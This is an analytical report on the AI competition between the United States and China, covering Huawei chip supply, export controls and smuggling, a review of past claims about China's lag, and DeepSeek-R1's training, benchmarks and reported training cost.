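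Outsiders have underestimated Huawei before. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) once put Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips, a very aggressive assumption that was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Even with such assumptions, CFR expected Huawei's computing output to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's was growing faster.

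Huawei's main problem now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and it expects Huawei's stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. More smuggling or faster progress by Chinese memory makers would change that forecast, though Epoch AI doesn't expect either to close the gap by 2030.

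Spending is harder to compare. China plans to invest $532 billion in AI computing over five years, or a little over $100 billion a year, according to Hart (2026) in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. Osmonbekov cites a Fortune estimate that large American technology companies will spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, roughly seven times as much. That ratio is only a rough guide because one figure is a national plan, the other is a forecast for a few companies, and they may not cover the same kinds of spending.

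Chip supply may limit China more than money does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $106 billion would buy 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year, well above Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits, and DeepSeek used it for V3 and R1. After the department tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia sold China another compliant chip, the H20. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the department required licenses for them in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of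 the chip.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and it never took full effect.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20. The rule that followed in January could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 by its specifications, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. But months later, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not shipped any. American rules required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing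 had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," equal to about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each, which is far fewer than a leading developer needs. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

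Smuggling has weakened export controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two approaches. One starts with indictments and news investigations that allege nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or went to the wrong buyer, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each probably sells. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI thinks investigators may have found anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of it.

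Trade statistics offer some independent support for claims that chips are smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling.

### Did the controls widen the gap?

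The controls have very likely widened the gap in chips. In an earlier analysis, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if China got no American chips through exports or smuggling. If Washington approved sales to China of Nvidia's B30A, a cut-down version of a newer chip, the ratio would fall below four.

It is unclear whether export controls have widened the gap in models, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them. The best evidence that they have is the trouble Chinese developers have had with domestic chips. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Domestic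 chips had more than half of the Chinese market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated frontier training (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

Critics reply that the controls pushed China to build its own industry and made American companies lose a huge market. One critic quoted by Tom's Hardware said the controls had "already largely backfired." Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. But these criticisms concern market share and self-sufficiency, and Huawei could gain both even if Chinese developers still had fewer and worse chips than they would have had with free trade.

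A better argument that the controls failed to widen the gap in models is that they encouraged efficiency. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers copied language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copying per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

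The study can't show that the controls caused these changes, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and interest in language models soared everywhere. More copying also doesn't necessarily lead to better frontier models.

The capability lag doesn't settle the dispute over export controls. It fell sharply between May 2024 and the release of R1, and has shown no clear trend since. If the controls were having a large and growing effect, the lag would probably have increased more clearly by now. But Chinese companies had H800s, H20s, smuggled chips and rented ones throughout this period, so the period was a poor test of what strict controls would do.

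### What the extra compute is for

A country with far fewer chips can still train a competitive model. Take the Horinger data center, which has just 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If Horinger achieved a third of its theoretical speed, repeating GPT-5's training would take

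$$\frac{6.6 \times 10^{25}}{81{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about four weeks. Kimi K2 Thinking's training would take less than two days, and Grok 4's about seven months. Huawei's weaker software could make all these times longer, but even twice as long would be manageable for a model like GPT-5.

Running a model for many users can require much more compute than training it. Running takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. That is a third of the training figure, so running a model takes as much compute as training it once users have processed three times as many tokens as were used in training. If a million copies of V3 each wrote 50 tokens a second for a year, they would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about 35 times what V3's training took. A Chinese model can therefore match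 an American one on a benchmark even if its developer could not run enough copies to serve as many customers.

Theoretical speed is a worse guide to how fast a chip can write text, which often depends more on how quickly the chip moves data in and out of memory. Assuming a price of $20,000 for Huawei's best new chip, the Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI finds that it offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, although the B300 has 3.4 times the arithmetic speed per dollar. But the 950DT needs HBM, which is scarce, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei can make only about 320,000 of the chips in 2026.

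Research also uses a lot of compute, because developers try many ideas on smaller models before committing to a large training run. Those with more chips can try more ideas. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world total, which tripled in 2025. A company can partly make up for having fewer chips by copying ideas that have worked elsewhere, but it still needs experiments to find new ones.

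Compute would matter even more if AI systems took over much of AI research, because the number of AI copies a company could run would limit how much research it could do. A small lag in model quality might then grow quickly. That forecast depends on how much of the research AI can do and whether Chinese companies could keep copying the results. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts the possibility of AI improving itself at the center of the American debate over export controls.

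### Forecasts for 2027

In late November 2026, several reports suggested that Chinese development was slowing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule on remote access could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

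EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) also reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year. The remote-access rule was about a week old when these reports appeared, so it can't have caused most of the delays so far.

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warns that export controls, immature Chinese chips and the action against distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The most recent estimates put the gap at two to five months, though in the spring CAISI found a gap close to nine months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

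Others expect efficiency to keep the gap small or close it. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November and says that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Osmonbekov also quotes Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, who finds that Chinese models do "reasonably well" on about 75 percent of the engineering tasks his company tracks, at a fifth of the American price. But Kanitkar still sees an American advantage on the most complex tasks, which matter most for the frontier. His findings help explain why businesses buy Chinese models, but they are weaker evidence that the lag is shrinking.

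A nine-month lag on the Progress Index seems possible if the delays are as bad as the reports suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag will reach nine months at the start of June 2027 unless a Chinese company releases a better model first. GLM-5.5 could prevent this if it comes out early that year and beats Kimi K3.1 Pro.

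## What was claimed about Chinese AI before 2025

People were calling the AI race close, or nearly lost, years before DeepSeek released R1. Judging such a claim means checking whether it was true when made, whether public evidence supported it at the time and, if it was a forecast, whether it came true.

Whether a claim was reasonable when it was made is a separate question from whether it was correct. In early 2024 it was reasonable to believe that China was two years behind, since a leading Chinese executive had said so, but benchmark scores now suggest a shorter lag. A prediction in 2017 that China would be only months behind by 2025 would have been correct, though there was little evidence for it at the time. A claim in 2017 that China was already that close would have been wrong.

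### Eric Schmidt's estimates, 2017 to 2021

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who later chaired government advisory bodies on technology, has given enough dated estimates to show how his view changed. In a 2017 speech, transcribed in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he summarized the Chinese government's AI plan as to catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate by 2030. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented this as his own prediction, and it is the first well-known estimate attributed to him. His summary was also a strong reading of the plan, which aimed for a world-leading level in only some technologies and applications by 2025.

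When an audience member asked Schmidt for his own estimate, he said he assumed that the American lead would last another five years but that China would catch up extremely quickly, so the two would "possibly" be level by then. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by that time.

His evidence was mostly about talent and ambition, and none of it showed how good Chinese AI systems were. Besides the plan, he mentioned Chinese success in programming contests and the many leading Chinese computer scientists who had come to watch Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player.

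The five years after Schmidt's speech ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Epoch AI has no scores for Chinese models from that year, but its later scores make it very unlikely that China had reached parity in language models by then. A year later, the best Chinese model with a score was Yi-34B, from the startup 01.AI. It scored 117 points, about level with GPT-3.5 Turbo and nearly nine points below GPT-4, which was almost eight months old.

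In January 2020 Eric Schmidt told a House committee that the United States was ahead of China in AI by most estimates (Schmidt 2020, *Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*). He cited the Global AI Index, a ranking based on 150 indicators, which gave the United States almost twice China's score. The index's makers projected that China would overtake the United States within five to ten years, and Schmidt thought that was about right. No Chinese model has taken the lead so far, but the forecast could still come true because the ten years end in January 2030.

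His reasons were that China had almost twice as many supercomputers as the United States and about 15 times as many 5G base stations, and that forecasters expected it to lead in the most-cited AI papers by 2025 and in total research spending by 2030. These are reasonable indicators of a country's technological potential, but some have little to do with AI, and a simple count can be misleading. In the standard ranking of supercomputers at the time, American machines had slightly more total computing power than Chinese ones, though there were about half as many of them.

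In February 2021, Schmidt told senators that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10," and that China was well ahead in areas like face recognition, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*. The same article opens by saying that he wanted the government to act to "catch up to China's lead."

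There was some evidence for a lag of one or two years. In April 2021, 11 months after OpenAI described GPT-3, researchers at Huawei described a slightly larger Chinese language model called PanGu-α. Size is a poor measure of quality, and PanGu-α was trained on far less text, so the lag at the time was probably longer than 11 months. Still, Schmidt's estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

In his opening statement at that hearing, he said more vaguely that China is catching up in AI "relatively soon, according to their doctrine" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Emerging Technologies*, 2021). As in 2017, he was using the Chinese government's goals as evidence of what China would achieve.

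### Two warnings in 2021

Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body that Congress had set up. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* in the commission's final report, published in March 2021, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications."

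This is a close-race claim about the present, but it is hard to test because the letter doesn't list the areas. MacroPolo's *American Leadership on AI Requires a Partisan Cease Fire* (2021) attributes the commission's stark assessment partly to China's rapid catch-up in research and in the deployment of AI systems. The claim was defensible in those senses, because China published a lot of AI research and used face recognition on a scale that no American city would have accepted. It would have been much harder to defend for large language models, which few people in Washington were thinking about in early 2021.

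The report's forecast was more cautious than the letter. It said China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader within a decade "if current trends do not change," as quoted in ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*. That condition makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because if China doesn't overtake the United States by 2031, someone can say that the trends changed. Washington did change one trend by restricting chip exports in October 2022. Schmidt had told the senators that the commission would recommend staying two generations ahead of China in semiconductors.

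DW reported in October 2021 that Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, had told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that the race was "already over." Chaillan had just resigned in protest at the slow pace of change in the military. He also described cyber defenses in some government departments as kindergarten level.

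Chaillan soon said that the newspaper had misquoted him. Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) reproduces his post correcting it, in which he denied saying that America had lost. He said he had meant that it would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up, but he still insisted that China was already leading in AI and cyber.

Chaillan knew the Pentagon's software well, and his complaints about it may have been entirely fair, but they are weak evidence about China. A country's military can be slow to adopt AI even if its companies build the best AI in the world, and this was probably true of the United States in 2021.

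### When most people thought China was well behind

ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the discussion because China had nothing as good. In April 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reported that Schmidt opposed a pause in AI development because it would "simply benefit China." His objection implied only that six months mattered, not that the race was close, since any pause benefits a competitor to some extent.

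Some researchers thought American fears of China were becoming exaggerated. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs, that Chinese language models were well behind, that their developers relied heavily on foreign research and chips, and that fear of China was therefore a poor reason not to regulate AI in the United States. Ding and Xiao had recently surveyed about two dozen Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023). The three based their argument on actual language models, which the earlier warnings had mostly ignored.

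Chinese executives agreed that Chinese developers were behind. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said they were possibly two years behind the leading American ones. In July Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation.

Schmidt's estimates were similar. Before the 2024 elections, he told TIME that he had concluded from a recent visit that China was two to three years behind. He repeated the figure at a conference in Washington in May 2024. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as calling such a lead "an eternity" and reports that he warned against regulating AI too early. In 2023 he had opposed a pause because China would gain from it, and now he opposed early regulation because America might lose its large lead. The two positions are compatible,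 but they show that people can cite either a small lead or a large one to argue against a policy they dislike.

By the ECI, the optimists who put the American lead at two to three years were overestimating it at the time. That same month, DeepSeek-V2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was 14 months old. A two-year lag would have put Chinese models at the American level of mid-2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

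In the summer of 2024, two other people who are often quoted as calling the race close said that the United States was ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the country could later lose its advantage, mainly because Chinese spies could steal the leading companies' methods and models and China could build power plants and data centers faster. In a Washington Post article that July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that America led but could not count on staying ahead. He did not estimate the gap.

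### November 2024

The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported on November 19 that Schmidt had told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China in the race to develop more powerful AI. His reasons were that China had more electric power for training, its government subsidized its AI companies, and export controls on chips had worked only "for a while." At the same forum in October 2023, he had said that America was leading.

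The article refers to China's "newfound lead," but it does not quote Schmidt saying that Chinese models were better. It also says that Chinese firms had matched American hardware by building powerful chips of their own. Schmidt said, more cautiously, that they "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off." The article's claim about chips was wrong, because Huawei was producing far less computing power than Nvidia and DeepSeek was training its next model on Nvidia chips.

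A short transcript of a Bloomberg interview, CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, suggests what had changed his mind. It is undated, but Schmidt was promoting a new book, which puts the interview in about the same month. He says that he had wrongly believed China was two to two and a half years behind, and that in the previous couple of weeks Chinese companies had released models that rivaled the best American ones. He names Alibaba's Qwen and one that the transcript calls "Hongyong," presumably Tencent's Hunyuan. He says China had either caught up or was very close behind.

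This is his first estimate based on particular language models. He was right to revise the old one, but he seems to have overcorrected. The best Chinese model with an ECI score that month was Qwen2.5-72B, released on September 19, with 129 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, already two months old, had 136. The first American models as good as Qwen2.5-72B had come out in May and June, so the lag was five to six months.

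Stronger evidence of a close race came days later. On November 20 DeepSeek released a preview of R1 and reported scores on competition mathematics comparable to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out ten weeks earlier. The results were DeepSeek's own and covered a narrow set of skills, but they showed that a Chinese company could reproduce the newest American technique within months. Alibaba released its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on November 28, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on December 26.

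The day after Schmidt's talk, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of intellectual work. The commission wrote of racing to AGI but gave no measure of how close China was. It didn't need one if the commissioners simply thought being first was worth the money, but it did assume that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI and might get there first.

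### The claims beside later measurements

The lag on each date in the table is the time since the release of the first American model to score at least as high on the ECI as the best Chinese model then available. The scores are in Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, which has none for Chinese models before June 2023.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What the speaker was measuring | Evidence at the time | Lag, months |
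|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt | China possibly level in five years | Talent and ambition | China's AI plan, programming contests | No data |
| January 2020 | Schmidt | US ahead, China to overtake in five to ten years | Supercomputers, 5G, papers, spending | An index with the US far ahead | No data |
| February 2021 | Schmidt | US one or two years ahead | AI in general | GPT-3, with no Chinese equivalent yet | No data |
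| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | China a peer in many areas | Research and deployment | Publications, face recognition | No data |
| October 2021 | Chaillan | China already leading | Mainly military adoption | His experience at the Pentagon | No data |
| April 2023 | Schmidt | A pause would benefit China | Nothing specific | No Chinese model as good as GPT-4 | No data |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | US two or three years ahead | AI in general | Chinese executives' own estimates | 14 |
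| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | US ahead but could lose its lead | Security and industrial capacity | Weak security at AI companies, Chinese construction | 15 |
| July 2024 | Altman | US ahead but not assured of staying so | Nothing specific | ChatGPT's successors still in front | 16 |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | US falling behind | Power, subsidies, chips, new models | Qwen2.5, Hunyuan | 5–6 |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission | US should race to AGI | Nothing specific | As above | 5–6 |

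The lag in July 2024 is longer than Epoch AI's maximum of 14 months because this simpler count continued from GPT-4's release until a better Chinese model appeared. The count is also sensitive to small differences in score. If DeepSeek-V2 had scored slightly higher than GPT-4 instead of slightly lower, the lag in May 2024 would have been little more than two months, counted from Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored only one point higher than DeepSeek-V2, and the margins of error on these models' scores are several points wide.

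By the same count, the release of Qwen2.5-72B in September cut the lag from 18 months to between three and four. The model scored less than four points higher than DeepSeek-V2, but that was enough to pass all the American models from the slow year after GPT-4. Schmidt's estimate fell from years to almost nothing between May and November, which is less erratic than it looks, because the measured lag also fell by most of a year.

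### What can be said for the speakers

Most of the early claims were not about language models, and that is their best defense. A senator who heard in 2021 that China was a peer in AI would have thought of surveillance cameras, drones and research papers, and the speaker probably did too. Schmidt may well have been right that China was ahead in face recognition. It would be unfair to mark these claims as false because of a chatbot benchmark devised later.

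But the speakers often drew conclusions about AI leadership as a whole from such measures. In his 2020 testimony, Schmidt cited 5G base stations and then raised the prospect of America losing its global leadership in critical technologies. In 2024, some people cited the old warnings as early signs of Chinese strength in frontier models, which the evidence behind those warnings had not covered.

Several of the claims were forecasts, and those that predicted a narrow gap did fairly well. In 2017 Schmidt predicted that China would possibly reach the same level as the United States in five years. It took about seven, if a lag of a few months counts as the same level, which is a good result for a technology forecast. The forecasts that China would take the lead have not come true so far, although those made in 2020 and 2021 still have years left.

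By late 2024, someone arguing that the race was close could also have correctly made the more precise claim that Chinese open models were overtaking American open ones. Claims about adoption would have been premature. According to Lambert and Brand's figures, Chinese models at about that time processed only about 3 percent of the text handled by open models on OpenRouter, a popular service for renting them. The share passed 70 percent 14 months later.

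Most of the speakers had goals that their claims could help advance. Schmidt's commission recommended $40 billion for AI research and described it as a modest down payment. Chaillan wanted the Pentagon to change, and Altman's company needed data centers and energy. These goals gave the speakers a reason to choose the most alarming measure available, and may explain why so few said which measure they were using. That doesn't make their claims wrong, and Toner and her co-authors also had a policy in mind.

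### Is race talk itself a problem?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), published before most of these claims were made, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of merely talking about one. They argued that if each side believes the other is racing, it may cut corners on safety and avoid cooperation, and that this belief can itself cause a race.

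The chip controls may be an example of American race talk pushing China to compete. American officials feared that China would catch up and restricted its access to chips, which gave Beijing a stronger reason to build its own industry. But China had published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, well before the controls, so American race talk can't have been the only cause of China's push, and it is hard to say how much the talk added.

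In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that there was little evidence of China racing toward AGI in the way American commentators described. This is a different question from how far behind China is. A Chinese company can release a model three months behind the frontier because it wants customers, and a government can spend heavily on AGI while its companies fall further behind. Benchmarks can show that the two countries' models are close in capability but not that the countries have the same goal, so the US-China Commission's recommendation needed evidence of Chinese intentions.

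Critics of talk about an AI race often compare it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign. In September 1961, working partly from spy satellite photographs, analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. Later accounts give an even lower Soviet number.

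The analysts of 1958 estimated what Soviet factories could produce, and the speakers of 2017 to 2021 similarly looked at what Chinese talent, spending and infrastructure might lead to. Both also gave weight to what the rival said about itself. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have. The Chinese plan described goals rather than existing capabilities, though Schmidt sometimes treated its dates almost as a schedule.

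The comparison with the missile gap fails because the outcomes differed. The Soviet Union never had the lead that Kennedy warned about, and it turned out to be several times weaker than forecast. China was behind when most of these people spoke, but it then came within months of the frontier. Anyone who dismissed the warnings in 2023 as another missile gap would have been right about the size of the American lead that year, but badly surprised by how much it had shrunk 18 months later.

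Evidence about Chinese AI was also much easier to get than evidence about Soviet missiles had been. Only a few officials could see the satellite photographs, so Kennedy could plausibly say he hadn't known. Anyone could download Qwen2.5 in the autumn of 2024 and test it against the American models.

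## DeepSeek-R1: what it showed and how it was read

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had launched the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier without disclosing its method. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the permissive MIT license and described how it had trained the model. A week later, American technology stocks fell sharply, and people who had not heard of DeepSeek before were discussing whether China had caught up.

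### Training on answers a program can check

DeepSeek started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model from December 2024. It then applied reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with test cases. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ if its answer is right. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

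$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

It adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, and it limits the size of each change. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an $A_i$ of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is right, its $A_i$ is +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. A problem that the model always solves or never solves has no effect, because all the rewards are equal.

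DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only this method. During 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also became much longer. Attempts in which the model checked its work were presumably right more often, so training made them more common, even though DeepSeek had not rewarded length or self-correction. Late in training, the word "wait" began to appear often in the middle of solutions.

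R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model did poorly on tasks like writing. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and about 800,000 further examples, about 200,000 of them unrelated to reasoning. In a final round of reinforcement learning, other models also scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these scores for only 400 steps. In one experiment with longer training, the score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming.

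### How close R1 came to o1

These are some of the scores DeepSeek published, in percent except for the Codeforces rating:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
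| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The two models may therefore not have been tested under the same conditions, so a difference of a point or two means little. The table still shows that R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can easily check the answers. R1 was weaker at science questions and editing code, and much weaker at recalling facts.

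R1's mathematics result held up on a test released after it was trained, which is better evidence because the questions can't have been in its training data. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems and o1 solved 80 percent, a difference of less than one problem out of 15.

Users liked R1 too. On January 24 it tied for first place on Arena with o1 and an experimental Google model, after the site adjusted its ratings for answer style. R1 did less well on broader tests. It is three points below o1 on the ECI, and SemiAnalysis put it 12 points behind on a mix of reasoning tests.

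R1's software engineering scores varied greatly with the test set-up. DeepSeek measured 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified using a program that takes the model through a fixed series of steps. CAISI later measured 25.4 percent, probably in part because its tests leave the model to navigate the code on its own. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing a change to a large program takes a long time.

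### The $5.6 million

The best-known number about R1 is really about V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the hours for which DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips for the main training, for extending the model to longer texts, and for the final fine-tuning. It multiplies the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000) \times \$2 = 2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 \approx \$5.6 \text{ million}$$

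On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that is about eight weeks of work.

Some people thought the number was fake. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reproduces a post calling DeepSeek a "state psyop" meant to make American AI unprofitable. But the hours are plausible. V3's size and the reported amount of text imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each chip would have averaged

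$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2{,}664{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14}$$

operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's top speed at the usual precision, and about a sixth of it in the faster 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Neither would be remarkable. The check does rely on DeepSeek's word for the amount of text.

As DeepSeek said in the same report, the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff costs, and it counts the rent of the chips rather than their purchase price. At about $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips would cost about $40 million. DeepSeek had also used an early model from the R1 series to produce training examples for V3, which must have cost money.

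A later version of the R1 paper also gives the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 as 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same price. More than two thirds of that went to R1-Zero. The total again excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and older chips. The $294,000 is about 5 percent of V3's cost, but Epoch AI's estimates, probably made without these figures, imply that the extra training added 18 percent to the compute.

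Adding the two gives $5.9 million for R1. Many people attributed V3's $5.6 million to R1, and if they meant the cost of final training runs, they were nearly right by coincidence. Sinofsky and Casado (2025), in *DeepSeek: America's Sputnik Moment for AI?*, listed "an alleged $5.6m cost" among R1's attractions. Quartz correctly attributed the figure to V3, the December model.

The more serious mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with everything American companies were spending. The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants* mentions the $5.6 million just before the billions that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had committed to data centers. Those data centers are for research, many future models and serving hundreds of millions of users. Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" because it omitted the cost of research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's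 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism applies more to how people used the number than to DeepSeek, which had stated the omission.

### The reaction in late January

Most of the world didn't notice R1 until almost a week after its release. By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day, Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. The company lost $593 billion in market value, a record one-day loss on Wall Street. Meyer (2025) put the loss across all American stocks at over $1 trillion.

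The sell-off is weak evidence about the gap between the two countries' models. Investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips and the profits of American AI companies, which could happen whichever country had the better model. They also learned nothing new about costs that Monday, because V3's training cost had been public for a month.

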